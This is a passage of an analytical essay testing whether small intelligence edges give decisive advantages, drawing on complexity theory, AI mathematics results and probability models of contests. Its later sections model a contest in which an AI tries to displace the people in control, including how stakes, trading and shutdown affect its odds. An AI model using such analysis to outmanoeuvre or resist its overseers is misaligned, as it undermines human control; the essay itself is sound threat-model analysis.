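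Fixed-parameter methods have a firmer guarantee. Their running time has the form f(k) × nᶜ, where n is the size of the instance, c is a constant and k measures some feature such as how tangled the connections between variables are. The running time can grow explosively with k, but it grows only polynomially with n. If the time is 2ᵏ × n, an instance with a million variables and a k of 20 takes about a trillion steps, which is feasible, whereas 2 to the power of a million steps is not. This fully explains why instances with a small k can be solved. It does not explain why solvers also succeed on many industrial formulas that have large values of the parameters theorists know how to use.

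Smoothed analysis explains why the simplex method, the standard way of solving problems like Cook's fractional tours, is fast on nearly all instances even though it takes exponential time on certain contrived ones. In 2001, Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng showed that adding a little random noise to the numbers in even the worst instance makes the expected running time of a version of the method polynomial. People hardly ever meet the bad instances because ordinary measurement error destroys them. This explanation is convincing for the simplex method but doesn't carry over to SAT, where there are no numbers to change slightly. Random changes to a formula's clauses can turn a meaningful problem into something closer to the random formulas that are hard for solvers.

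Theory explains the simplex method well, some SAT instances completely, and the everyday success of SAT solvers only in part. We therefore can't assume that an unsolved task has a hidden regularity that a smarter mind could find.

### Proteins

Protein folding was one of Naam's examples of exponential difficulty, and the one that has held up least well. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. In a much-studied simplified model, each amino acid either avoids water or doesn't, and the problem is to arrange the chain on a grid so that as many water-avoiding units as possible are together. Theorists proved in the 1990s that this problem is NP-hard. Real proteins nevertheless fold by themselves, many of them in less than a second.

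Proteins don't solve an NP-hard problem by folding quickly. In *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality*, Aaronson tests the folklore that soap films between two glass plates find the shortest network connecting a set of pegs, which is an NP-hard problem. The film usually formed the shortest network with three or four pegs, but often didn't with more. The same pegs could also give different networks on different dips, because the film settles in any arrangement that small movements can't improve. Aaronson thinks that proteins, unlike soap films, probably evolved to avoid getting stuck this way, because one that folded unpredictably would harm the organism that relied on it. Prions show that proteins still sometimes get stuck. There is no particular reason to expect an artificial protein designed to encode a hard SAT instance to fold quickly or reliably.

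Evolution had therefore selected easy instances, and a machine could learn what they have in common. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which far outperformed every other entrant in the field's 2020 blind prediction contest, learned from the known structures of natural proteins. It also compares a protein with its evolutionary relatives, because two positions along the chain that tend to mutate together across many species are probably touching in the folded shape. The hardness theorem still covers arbitrary chains, but biologists mostly want the shapes of proteins that exist, and on those AlphaFold had a large edge over methods that people had refined for decades.

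### The band-gap argument

In 2023 titotal, who works in computational physics, gave an example that looks harder. The band gap of a material is a range of energies that its electrons cannot have. It determines the colour of an LED and which light a solar cell absorbs. titotal asked how long it would take to calculate the band gap of an arbitrary unseen material to within one per cent from its crystal structure and chemical make-up, and answered that no known method can guarantee this accuracy in any practical time.

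As in Naam's chemistry example, an exact answer would require solving Schrödinger's equation with every electron interacting with every other. If each of N electrons can be at any of 10 points in each of three dimensions, the description needs 10³ᴺ numbers. For the 28 electrons in titotal's example of a salt crystal, that is 10⁸⁴, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Physicists therefore use approximations, and titotal compared two. The local density approximation (LDA) treats the electrons at each point as if they belonged to a uniform soup, and its computing time grows as N³. The GW method represents their interactions more faithfully, and its computing time grows as N⁴. titotal assumed that a small LDA calculation takes one minute on a 128-core machine, ignored differences in constant factors, and got the following times.

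| Electrons | LDA | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | about 16 hours | about 2 years |
| 10,000 | about 2 years | about 19,000 years |

LDA often gets band gaps wrong by a factor of two or more. A quick version of GW still misses some by 20 per cent. In the 2006 comparison that titotal used, the full version was occasionally exactly right but erred by 7 per cent for calcium oxide, 11 per cent for zinc oxide and 8 per cent for diamond, which has a very simple structure.

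Both methods run in polynomial time, so the table is not an example of exponential growth. A thousand times more computing would let LDA handle ten times as many electrons and GW between five and six times as many, but it would not reduce the errors, because the quality of the approximation limits accuracy. titotal writes of a hard mathematical limit to what is achievable in finite time. Some limit must exist, but nobody has shown that it keeps the error above one per cent for real materials. Norbert Schuch and Frank Verstraete showed in 2009 that computing the exact ingredient that methods like LDA approximate is, in general, at least as hard as every problem in a quantum counterpart of NP. Like the chess theorems, this result concerns the worst case, so it does not show that the calculation is hard for diamond.

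One commenter, a former experimentalist, asked whether physicists would still be using GW for diamond after another century of work, and suspected that a clever theorist who cared only about diamond could already do better with methods made for it. Another pointed to AlphaFold, which had beaten human approximations to a problem whose underlying equations are just as difficult. titotal answered that one problem turning out easier than expected is no evidence about another, that AlphaFold was about 90 per cent accurate, not 99.9, and that it had beaten rules of thumb, while band-gap methods start from a known equation. A third commenter thought that band gaps depend more on quantum mechanics than protein folding does, since classical models of proteins work fairly well. The comments show that a breakthrough is possible, but titotal's answer gives fair reason not to count on one.

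Machine learning has since improved the approximations, though for the energies of molecules rather than the band gaps of crystals. titotal had acknowledged that better functionals, the formulas that represent the electrons' interactions, might raise accuracy. In 2025 Microsoft researchers presented Skala, a functional that a neural network had learned from a large set of accurate molecular energies. They reported errors of about one kilocalorie per mole, the usual standard for chemical accuracy, in the energy needed to split small molecules into atoms. Skala needs about as much computation as simple functionals. This is a real advance on a problem where people had made slow progress for decades. But better energies won't necessarily give better band gaps, because the gap in the simplified equations differs from the material's true gap even when the functional is exact.

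titotal's claim therefore stands as a claim about guarantees for every material. It does less to show that an AI would gain little over people, who have the same 8 per cent error on diamond. Physicists already get good use out of inaccurate methods by running cheap calculations on thousands of candidate materials, discarding most of them and making only the few that survive. A rival whose errors were half as large would waste fewer experiments. titotal's stronger point is that it would still need some. A plan that has to work the first time, in secret and on calculation alone, is much more exposed to such errors than a laboratory that can try again.

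### When both sides have the solver

Even if every result in this section holds, structure may not favour the more intelligent side, because once someone publishes a program that exploits a regularity, everyone can run it, just as both players can use the rule for nim. SAT solving works largely like this. Codel and colleagues note that the competition's rules require entrants to publish their code, and the top three solvers of 2025 are all named after Kissat, an open-source solver by Armin Biere's group. The University of Freiburg's *FLoC 2026 Olympics Medals* reports that Biere won a prize for programs that became the basis of many competition winners. With so much shared code, first and third place differed by ten formulas out of 400. Even the AI agents at NVIDIA started from other people's published solvers.

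Structure gives a lasting edge only to a side that finds it first and keeps it secret, or that uses the common tools better. Green and colleagues' specialist solvers are an example of better use, since they contain only methods already in the literature and gained by matching those methods to formulas. But a rival with access to the same AI could do the same for $37 a solver.

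## Solving a problem by describing it differently

One of Green and colleagues' specialist solvers was fast because it counted rooks instead of trying to place them. Reformulating a problem this way could undermine the third step on Gwern's list, that the best agent solves only slightly larger tasks than its rivals, because that step depends on both sides doing the same kind of search.

### Two puzzles that need no search

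The binary rule for nim is another reformulation. A player who knows only the legal moves has to look ahead, and there are 431,128 possible games from heaps of 3, 4 and 5. A program that remembers the positions it has already judged needs to consider at most 120 positions, but remembering them soon stops being enough as the heaps grow in size and number. Ten heaps of a thousand counters allow more than 10²³ positions, even if the order of the heaps doesn't matter.

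The rule replaces the search with one calculation, the exclusive-or of the heap sizes written in binary. The result has a 1 for each column with an odd number of ones and a 0 for every other column. A winning move is one that makes the result zero. Heaps of 3, 4 and 5 (011, 100 and 101) give 010, or 2, and taking 2 counters from the heap of 3 makes the result zero.

The rule works because changing one heap changes at least one binary digit, so every move from a zero result gives a nonzero one. A player facing a nonzero result can always return it to zero by picking a heap with a 1 in the leftmost column that has an odd number of 1s, then flipping that heap's digit in every such column. This makes the heap smaller, so the move is legal. The empty table has a result of zero, so whoever keeps restoring zero takes the last counter. With ten heaps of a thousand, the player only has to line up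 ten numbers of ten binary digits each.

In the mutilated chessboard puzzle, a chessboard is missing two diagonally opposite corners, and the task is to determine whether 31 dominoes, each covering two adjacent squares, can cover the remaining 62 squares. An intact board has 12,988,816 complete coverings, so trying placements is a poor way to show that the cut board has none. But diagonally opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Each domino covers one square of each colour, so 31 dominoes can't cover the board. The same argument works on a board with a million squares.

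In *Creative Solutions to Problems*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1999) used this puzzle to define a creative solution as one that involves concepts not found in the statement of the problem or the general knowledge around it. Colour is such a concept if the puzzle is given on a plain grid. His definition covers only the solution, so it applies equally to people and machines.

Craig Kaplan and Herbert Simon's *In Search of Insight* (1990) examines how people find the colour argument. Kaplan and Simon gave each group a plain board, a coloured board, or a board with alternate squares labelled "black" and "pink" or "bread" and "butter". People who got stuck received hints. The bread-and-butter group solved the puzzle fastest and the plain-board group slowest, although the problem was identical. Most people began by trying to place dominoes, and one graduate student spent 18 hours and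 filled 61 pages of a notebook without solving it. Noticing that failed attempts always left two squares of the same kind uncovered helped people find the solution. The words "bread" and "butter" made this easier to notice because people already think of them as a pair.

Background knowledge helps too. Bilalić, Graf and colleagues (2019) found in *When the Solution Is on the Doorstep* that chess experts did better on the puzzle but had less of an "Aha!" experience. They are used to thinking about the colours of squares, so they didn't have to change how they saw the problem as much.

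### Pigeons, holes and new definitions

Proof theorists study how long proofs have to be, so they can measure how much a new description shortens a proof. Their standard example is the pigeonhole principle: if there is one more pigeon than holes, two pigeons must share a hole. As a SAT formula, it has a variable for each pair of pigeon and hole, such as "pigeon 3 is in hole 2", and clauses requiring that every pigeon has a hole and that no two share one. The task is to prove that the formula has no solution.

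Resolution is a simple way to do this. From "a or b" and "not a, or c", a prover can derive "b or c", because a is either false or true. The prover keeps combining clauses until it reaches a contradiction. Clause learning in SAT solvers consists of steps like these, so a solver that uses nothing else can't be faster than the shortest resolution proof allows. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that resolution proofs of the pigeonhole principle must grow exponentially with the number of holes. It's easy to see by counting that there are too many pigeons for the holes, but resolution has no convenient way to express a count.

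Stephen Cook had already shown in 1976 that the proofs become polynomial if the prover can define new variables as abbreviations for combinations of old ones. For example, if four pigeons occupied three holes without sharing, Cook's method would set aside pigeon 4 and hole 3, and move any other pigeon in hole 3 into pigeon 4's old hole. Three pigeons would then occupy two holes without sharing. Repeating the step would leave two pigeons in one hole, which is a contradiction. The new variables describe where each pigeon is in the smaller arrangement. For n holes, the prover performs the step n − 1 times, and each step takes a polynomial number of lines.

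The same is true of the mutilated chessboard problem. According to the encyclopedia article *Mutilated chessboard problem*, plain resolution proofs grow exponentially with the size of the board, but additional variables allow short proofs.

For these problems, the third step on Gwern's list is wrong. Suppose one agent is restricted to resolution and another knows Cook's definitions. A thousand times more computing lets the first agent handle a few more pigeons, while the second can handle hundreds without any extra computing. Both agents have the same problem and could even have the same hardware.

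### The search for a description

A sceptic can fairly reply that although Cook's theorem establishes that suitable definitions exist, an agent still has to find them. A definition can abbreviate any combination of variables, and later definitions can build on earlier ones, so there are far too many to try. Searching for a suitable description may therefore be just as hard as searching for a solution.

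In 2019 Albert Atserias and Moritz Müller proved that finding short resolution proofs is NP-hard, even if the proofs can be somewhat longer than the shortest. Unless P = NP, no fast method can find a short resolution proof whenever one exists. Allowing new definitions doesn't obviously help, because Jan Krajíček and Pavel Pudlák showed in the 1990s that a fast method for always finding short proofs with definitions would break the widely used RSA cipher. Most theorists also believe that in every proof system, some contradictory formulas have no short proof.

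The shared-limits argument therefore still applies in a modified form, because everyone has to search for good descriptions and that search is intractable too. But the modified argument has the same gap as the original, since the theorems describe the worst case and don't show how two searchers compare. Kaplan and Simon's participants used cues instead of going through all possible descriptions, and the chess experts used experience. An agent can have more or less of either. The sceptic can reply that nothing here gives a reason to expect the smarter agent to find the right description in any particular case. I think that is correct as far as the theorems go, so the question depends on evidence about what agents have actually found.

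Sceptics' second answer is that a good description, like a published solver, doesn't stay exclusive. Charles Bouton published the theory of nim in 1901, and anyone can now learn it in a few minutes. Learners can also adapt what they have been taught. A person who knows the domino argument, for example, has a decent chance of finding a similar one for covering a full chessboard with 21 bars of three squares and a single loose square. Two colours don't help, but with three colours in diagonal stripes, every bar covers one square of each colour. One colour has 22 squares and the others have 21, so the loose square must be on the colour with 22. Stripes along the other diagonal give a second condition, and only four squares meet both.

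Barak and Edelman make the general point that people became powerful by passing on knowledge. In their view, Newton's advantage over Archimedes was that he lived later and could build on more of other people's work. Checking a solution also usually takes little computation. For example, a computer can check a resolution proof line by line in time that grows modestly with its length. So an agent with a better description stays ahead only until its rivals learn it.

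### Matrix products and the Tower of Hanoi

In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose changes to a program and automatic tests select the best versions. One of its tasks was to find a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices (grids of numbers) using as few multiplications as possible. The schoolbook method uses 64. Volker Strassen showed in 1969 how to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying his method twice gives 49 for the 4 × 4 case. AlphaEvolve found a method that uses 48 and works for complex numbers.

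The saving is only two per cent, but it compounds, because the method can treat a large matrix as a 4 × 4 grid of smaller ones, and each of those in the same way. After ten levels, for matrices with about a million rows, it uses 19 per cent fewer multiplications than Strassen's. It is less impressive as an example of reformulation, because mathematicians had long since restated the task as splitting a three-dimensional array of numbers into as few simple pieces as possible, and AlphaEvolve improved the program that looks for those pieces. Within weeks, Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic matched AlphaEvolve's count with a 48-multiplication method that doesn't need complex numbers.

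The following month, a dispute began over the difference between describing a solution and writing it out. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Apple researchers gave AI models puzzles of increasing size, including the Tower of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as needed. The player can move only one disk at a time and can't place a larger disk on a smaller one. Moving n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and the models had to list every move. Their accuracy collapsed at around ten disks, which need 1,023 moves, and the researchers took this as a sign of basic limits in the models' reasoning.

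Alex Lawsen replied, in a comment written with an AI model and partly as a joke, that long lists of moves ran into limits on the models' output. He also noted that some of the larger river-crossing puzzles in the same study had no solution. Several models gave him a program that would print the moves for the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks when he asked for one. The list has 32,767 moves, but the program needs only a few lines: move everything except the largest disk out of the way, move the largest, then put the rest back on top of it.

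Lawsen's test was small, but it is fair evidence that failing to write out a long answer differs from failing to find a short one. It doesn't show that the models can discover short descriptions, because the Hanoi program is in many textbooks. It also doesn't explain everything Apple's researchers found. When they gave models the procedure in advance, the models still failed to carry it out at about the same puzzle size.

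### Open mathematical problems

Unsolved problems are a better test of discovery because no textbook contains the answer, but announcements of solutions can mislead. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then an OpenAI vice president, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The model had in fact found existing solutions in the literature. Companies also tend to announce successes without saying how many problems their models tried.

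*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) avoided this by fixing the list in advance. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, chose 68 open conjectures that he considered difficult and important. Each AI model had one attempt at each conjecture, with a $300 budget, a 72-hour limit and no internet access. It had to submit a proof or disproof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

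Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra's two successes were probably not luck, because it solved one problem in all six attempts and the other in all four. With larger budgets and more attempts, it solved three further problems, while 172 attempts at 56 others failed. All this cost more than $220,000. AI models only months apart therefore showed a real difference on a few problems and no visible difference on most.

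The scores may understate what the models can do, because writing a proof in Lean can take far more work than finding it. Epoch AI cites an earlier OpenAI result on the unit-distance problem, whose 18-page proof became 1.2 million lines of Lean.

One of Astra's additional solutions is a particularly clear example of reformulating a problem. The Erdős–Sós conjecture, from 1962, states that a network of n points joined by more than (k − 2)n/2 lines must contain every tree on k points, where a tree is a connected network without loops. With k = 4, any network with more lines than points contains every four-point tree. The obvious approach is to look for the tree inside the network, but mathematicians had made this work only in special cases.

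Astra's proof counts orderings instead, as Adamczewski and Bloom explain. It goes through every possible order of the points, counts how many points have a line to the first one in each order, and adds up these counts. Each point comes first in (n − 1)! orders, so a network with m lines gives a total of 2m(n − 1)!. By induction, if the network doesn't contain the tree, the total is at most (k − 2)n!. Dividing both by (n − 1)! gives 2m ≤ (k − 2)n, so a network with more lines than that must contain the tree. Adamczewski and Bloom call the proof surprisingly short and elegant. Specialists had missed it for over sixty years, so this problem had a good deal of headroom even though a short answer existed.

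Other results depended less on a new idea than on trying what people had neglected. The unit-distance result was a disproof, and Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that it used existing mathematical tools. The Harvard mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood thought people had probably made less progress because they believed the conjecture. Two of Astra's five solutions also went against what Erdős expected. Willingness to spend hours on an unpromising direction is an advantage, but it is easier for rivals to copy than a deeper understanding.

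Progress since then has been fast. Epoch AI's running record, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), lists 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved by 29 October, many of them in a large OpenAI release that month. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that an unreleased model had attempted about 4,000 problems and that OpenAI published 722 manuscripts. These manuscripts need more caution than the benchmark results. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error and revised fourteen, and only about 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean version.

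### A claim about hardness itself

On 26 October OpenAI also claimed to have disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. The hypothesis is that every method for 3-SAT takes exponential time on the worst instances. It is stronger than P ≠ NP, which would still allow methods that are slower than polynomial but faster than exponential. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, OpenAI's model produced such a method, and a Lean check confirmed a slightly weaker version that is still enough for the disproof. Impagliazzo and Paturi are organising an independent review with Ryan Williams of MIT.

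If the result survives, it removes one reason for thinking that hard problems must follow the 2ⁿ row of the scaling table. Gwern had listed among his objections the possibility that a widely believed conjecture about hardness might turn out to be false. The result makes no practical difference so far. Anthropic also announced a disproof, and *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026) reports that Anthropic's method beats brute force only on formulas with more than 10^10,000 variables. Nobody could write down a formula that long, because the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms.

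### How long a discovery stays exclusive

The sceptics' point about rivals catching up assumes that a discovery is easy both to check and to teach. The Erdős–Sós proof is both, but the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November is only easy to check. Mathematicians had been trying to prove the hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are distributed, since 1859. Alpöge worked with Anthropic's model Claude and released 17 million lines of Lean. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that the steps were valid, but expected to spend months working out the ideas.

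Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he understood. Claude then supplied key steps, and Alpöge himself admits that he isn't yet an expert in those parts, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026). Lean confirms only that a proof establishes the formal statement at the top of the file, so a person has to make sure that this statement is the intended problem. When the newspaper reported on the proof, nobody outside the team had said they had checked this.

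Someone who understands the domino argument can adapt it to three-square bars. A rival that can verify a proof without following it may know that the method works but be unable to adapt it, which could prolong a lead. Still, leads in mathematics have mostly been short. After OpenAI announced ten results by Astra in August, people tried other models on the same questions, and two of them proved one of the results in ordinary chat sessions, according to a comment quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, about whether the equations for fluids can break down, came 12 hours after a rival team's announcement.

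However, nearly all these rivals had powerful AI of their own, so the speed with which one laboratory matches another is not evidence that people can keep up without AI. The main exception is Alessandro Maria Masullo, who wrote a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann Hypothesis without AI and had shared it with other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement. But a single draft that mathematicians are still checking is weak evidence that people can keep up unaided.

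## Mathematical models of small edges in contests

Even a short lead matters if small advantages decide contests. The fourth step on Gwern's list assumes the opposite, that slightly better performance earns only a slightly greater reward. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, disagrees with that assumption: "Even small intellectual advantages can translate into large practical advantages". For a contest with known rules, probability theory can show which view is right. The answer depends heavily on how many rounds there are and how much each side can lose before it is eliminated.

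### Elo ratings and draws

If one chess player's Elo rating is d points above another's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)).

For a gap of 100 points, 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56, so E is 1/1.56, or 0.64. A gap of 200 points gives 0.76. At 400 points, the stronger player's expected score is ten times the opponent's. Only the gap matters, so a player rated 1500 has the same expected score against one rated 1400 as a player rated 2800 has against one rated 2700. The official rating table of the international chess federation (FIDE, 2023) also gives 0.64 and 0.76, but it differs slightly from the formula at larger gaps.

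FIDE labels these numbers "scoring probability", which is easy to misread as the probability of winning. A draw scores half a point, so a score of 0.64 could mean 64 wins and 36 losses in a hundred games, or 28 wins and 72 draws. Szczecinski and Djebbi (2019), in *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm*, point out that Elo's system counts draws without modelling how often they happen. They show that it implicitly assumes a stronger player with expected score E wins with probability E², draws with probability 2E(1 − E) and loses with probability (1 − E)². For a 100-point gap, this gives 41 per cent wins, 46 per cent draws and 13 per cent losses.

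The difference between expected score and probability of winning matters when a draw suits one side. Suppose an AI has to displace the people who run something, while they only have to stay in control. With an expected score of 0.64, the AI might then succeed 64, 41 or 28 per cent of the time, depending on how often the contest is drawn.

### How a series enlarges an edge

Suppose there are no draws and the stronger player wins each game with probability p = 0.64 and loses with probability q = 1 − p. The first player to win three games wins a best-of-five match. The stronger player wins 3–0 with probability p³, 3–1 with probability 3p³q, and 3–2 with probability 6p³q². (The 3 and the 6 count the possible orders of the losses, since the last game must be a win.) The three probabilities are about 0.262, 0.283 and 0.204, so the stronger player wins about 75 per cent of matches.

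Gwern applies this calculation to Carlsen's record rating of 2882 and the 3358 of Komodo, probably the top chess program in 2016. The gap of 476 points gives Komodo an expected score of 0.94. Gwern treats this as a 94 per cent chance of winning each game, which is right only if no game is drawn, and concludes that Komodo would win about 99.8 per cent of five-game matches. Under the draw model that Szczecinski and Djebbi derived, Komodo would win only 88 per cent of games, but it would draw 11 per cent and lose fewer than one in 200. It would then outscore Carlsen in about 99.98 per cent of five-game matches. A bigger doubt is whether the 476-point gap means much, because programs earn their ratings mainly against other programs and Carlsen earned his against people.

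Draws make more difference when the gap between players is small. *Tied Pools and Drawn Games* (2025) notes that in a standard model with draws, the strength ratio implied by a given score depends on how many games the two players draw. A score of 0.64 means 1.8 wins for every loss if there are no draws, and about 3.2 if 46 per cent of games are drawn. If draws are ignored and the first player to win three games wins the match, the stronger player wins 75 per cent of matches in the first case and 91 per cent in the second, although the rating gap is 100 points in both.

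Longer series enlarge much smaller edges. The table gives the chance of winning more than half of the rounds, assuming no draws.

| Chance of winning each round | 5 rounds | 101 rounds | 1,001 rounds | 10,001 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 52% | 58% | 74% | 98% |
| 55% | 59% | 84% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 64% | 75% | 99.8% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A round changes the overall result only if the other rounds split evenly. For N rounds, the probability of an even split is about √(2/(πN)). Any of the N rounds could be the deciding one, so a small increase in the chance of winning each round raises the chance of overall victory by about √(2N/π) times as much. With 101 rounds that factor is about 8, so a side that wins each round with probability 51 per cent, rather than 50, has about a 58 per cent chance of overall victory. The factor grows with the square root of N, so a side with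 half the edge needs four times as many rounds for the same chance of winning.

Martín, Martínez and Buldú (2026), in *Beyond the Federer paradox in tennis*, found that this formula is accurate to within 5 per cent for tennis, badminton, volleyball and table tennis. A match's format affects the better player's chance of winning almost entirely through the number of points played, rather than how they are arranged into games and sets. A player who wins 52.5 per cent of points wins 80 per cent of five-set tennis matches, but would need 54.6 per cent of points to win 80 per cent of five-game table tennis matches.

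### Tennis points and fatal mistakes

To win a tennis game, a player must win at least four points and lead by at least two. In *Game, Set, Match*, Peña, Das and Wu (2026) assume that the server wins each point with probability p and loses it with probability q = 1 − p, regardless of earlier points. The server can win the game without losing a point (probability p⁴), after losing one (4p⁴q) or after losing two (10p⁴q²). The score can also reach three points each, with probability 20p³q³. A player then has to get two points ahead to win, and the server does so first with probability p²/(p² + q²). For p = 0.55, these four ways of winning have probabilities of 0.09, 0.16, 0.19 and 0.18, so the server wins the game with probability of about 0.62.

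If the same player has a 55 per cent chance of winning each point, including on the opponent's serve, they win 62 per cent of games, about 81.5 per cent of sets and 95 per cent of best-of-five-set matches. This is a counterexample to the fourth step on Gwern's list, at least for contests scored like tennis.

A single lost point matters little in tennis, but in some games the first serious mistake loses. Suppose one player makes such a mistake on 1 per cent of moves and the other on 2 per cent. In games where someone makes a serious mistake, the weaker player errs first about two-thirds of the time, however long the game lasts. A longer game only makes a draw less likely. If each player makes 40 moves, about 30 per cent of games end without a serious mistake. The stronger player's edge therefore depends on the ratio of the two error rates, and more moves don't increase it.

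*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) derives Elo's formula from a model of this kind. Each side scores at random at its own constant rate, and the formula gives the chance that a particular score belongs to one side. If a side scores when its opponent makes a fatal mistake, a player who halves their own rate of fatal mistakes gains 120 Elo points. Komodo's 476-point lead over Carlsen would then mean that it makes one fatal mistake for every 15 or 16 of his.

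An edge is amplified again if players can survive single mistakes and the effects of those mistakes add up. Suppose a player loses only after making three more small mistakes than the opponent. If one side makes mistakes half as often as the other, its odds of winning are 2³ to 1, or 89 per cent. If the margin is five mistakes, the odds are 2⁵ to 1, or 97 per cent.

Gwern describes a plan in which every step has to succeed as a "leaky pipeline" and argues that small advantages build up along it. With 100 steps, an agent that fails 1 per cent of them completes the plan 37 per cent of the time, and one that fails 2 per cent completes it 13 per cent of the time, so the better agent is nearly three times as likely to succeed. With 500 steps it is about 160 times as likely, but it succeeds less than 1 per cent of the time. Adding steps therefore increases the better agent's relative advantage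 but makes the plan a bad one for both agents. The sceptics are right to distrust long plans with no room for error, unless the error rate is tiny. At one failure per 10,000 steps, the 500-step plan works 95 per cent of the time.

### Skill against resources

A sceptic might accept this but reply that people own nearly everything at the start, so an AI could run out of resources before its edge makes a difference. The gambler's ruin problem is a precise version of this objection. Two players start with stakes of *a* and *b* units. The loser of each round gives the winner one unit, and they play until one of them has nothing. Abraham de Moivre solved the problem in 1711, according to LibreTexts' *Gambler's Ruin*.

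Suppose the player with *a* units wins each round with probability p and loses it with probability q. That player's chance of final victory from any position is p times the chance with one unit more, plus q times the chance with one unit less. It follows that each additional unit raises the chance of victory by q/p times as much as the unit before it. If p is larger than q, the first few units are worth the most. Adding up their contributions gives

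P = (1 − (q/p)ᵃ) / (1 − (q/p)ᵃ⁺ᵇ).

If p and q are equal, P is just a/(a + b), the player's share of the total.

If both sides start with 50 units and one has a 51 per cent chance of winning each round, the side with that edge wins the contest about 88 per cent of the time. If it starts with 10 units against 90, it wins only about 34 per cent of the time. That is much better than the 10 per cent it would have without the edge, but the richer, less skilful side is still more likely to win. The table also shows the effect of staking more or less on each round.

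| Chance of winning each round | 50 against 50, staking 1 | 10 against 90, staking 10 | 10 against 90, staking 1 | 10 against 90, staking ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 51% | 88% | 12% | 34% | 55% |
| 55% | over 99.9% | 21% | 87% | 98% |

The rejoinder is correct for a small edge and large stakes, but it weakens quickly as the edge grows or the stakes shrink. With a 55 per cent chance of winning each round, a side with a ninth of its opponent's resources wins the contest 87 per cent of the time. That figure would barely change if the opponent's resources were unlimited. A worked example in lecture notes from Columbia University gives a player with 10 units and roughly this edge a 0.86 chance of growing rich without limit. The danger to the poorer side comes almost entirely from early losses, because its edge protects it once it has built up a reserve.

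Much then depends on who sets the stakes, because the more skilful side does better over many small rounds and the richer side does better over a few large ones. An AI that could make thousands of minor trades, each too small to ruin it, would have the conditions that favour skill. If people noticed and moved to shut it down at once, it would have to stake everything it has in a single round. Playing many small rounds also takes time. If each side starts with 50 units, stakes one unit per round, and the more skilful side has a 51 per cent chance of winning each round, the contest lasts about 1,900 rounds on average. That many rounds can be completed quickly in high-frequency trading but would take a very long time in diplomacy.

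### When the rounds are not alike

These calculations assume many independent rounds with fixed rules and a constant edge. Peña and colleagues call the assumptions of independence and a constant edge unrealistic even for tennis. The size of the resulting error depends on which assumption fails and how badly.

Roger Federer won 54.1 per cent of his points between 1991 and 2025, according to Martín and colleagues. With that same edge in every match, he would have won 86 per cent of three-set matches and 91 per cent of five-set ones. He actually won 81.7 per cent of his matches overall, mainly because 54 per cent is an average over opponents of very different strength. If he had won half the points against half of his opponents and 58 per cent against the rest, his average would still have been 54 per cent, but he could not have won more than 75 per cent of his matches. Similarly, an AI with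 an average edge over people could be far ahead in some contests but level in others, including the most important one.

An edge can also shrink as the other side learns. Over 1,001 rounds, a side with a constant 51 per cent chance of winning each round has a 74 per cent chance of winning overall. If its rival copies its methods after 100 rounds and the remaining rounds are even, that chance falls below 53 per cent. The edge may instead grow if each win helps with the next, but these models do not include such compounding.

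Tennis points departed only slightly from independence. Players won 4.7 per cent of matches with fewer than half of the points, about 16 per cent more often than Martín and colleagues' model of independent points predicts, and only 5 per cent more often once the model includes the serve. Over a long series, a modest dependence between rounds can matter far more. If every pair of the 1,001 rounds has a correlation of just 0.01, the results vary about as much as those of 91 independent rounds, and the 74 per cent chance of winning the series falls to about 58 per cent. A thousand copies of one AI model may well share the same blind spot. An opponent who finds it can beat them all in the same way, so their thousand decisions are far from a thousand independent chances for a small edge to show.

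Some rounds also count for more than others. In Martín and colleagues' model, a player who wins 49 per cent of ordinary points can still win most matches by winning about 52.4 per cent of the points that could end a game. The Italian player Fabio Fognini won 51.2 per cent of his 774 matches with 49.4 per cent of the points, mostly by winning close sets and losing others heavily. Such players are rare, because the important points in tennis are either so frequent that winning them raises a player's total or so few that only a huge advantage on them helps. In a conflict where a single decision outweighs all the others, nothing similar protects the side that is better on average.

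The models' assumption that the rules are fixed is probably their least realistic one outside sport. A losing tennis player can't add a set, refuse to continue or take away the opponent's racket, but people losing to an AI could try to do the equivalent by changing a law, closing a market or cutting off its computers. The AI might also change the rules, and the models can't predict which side would do it better.

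### A contest that happens only once

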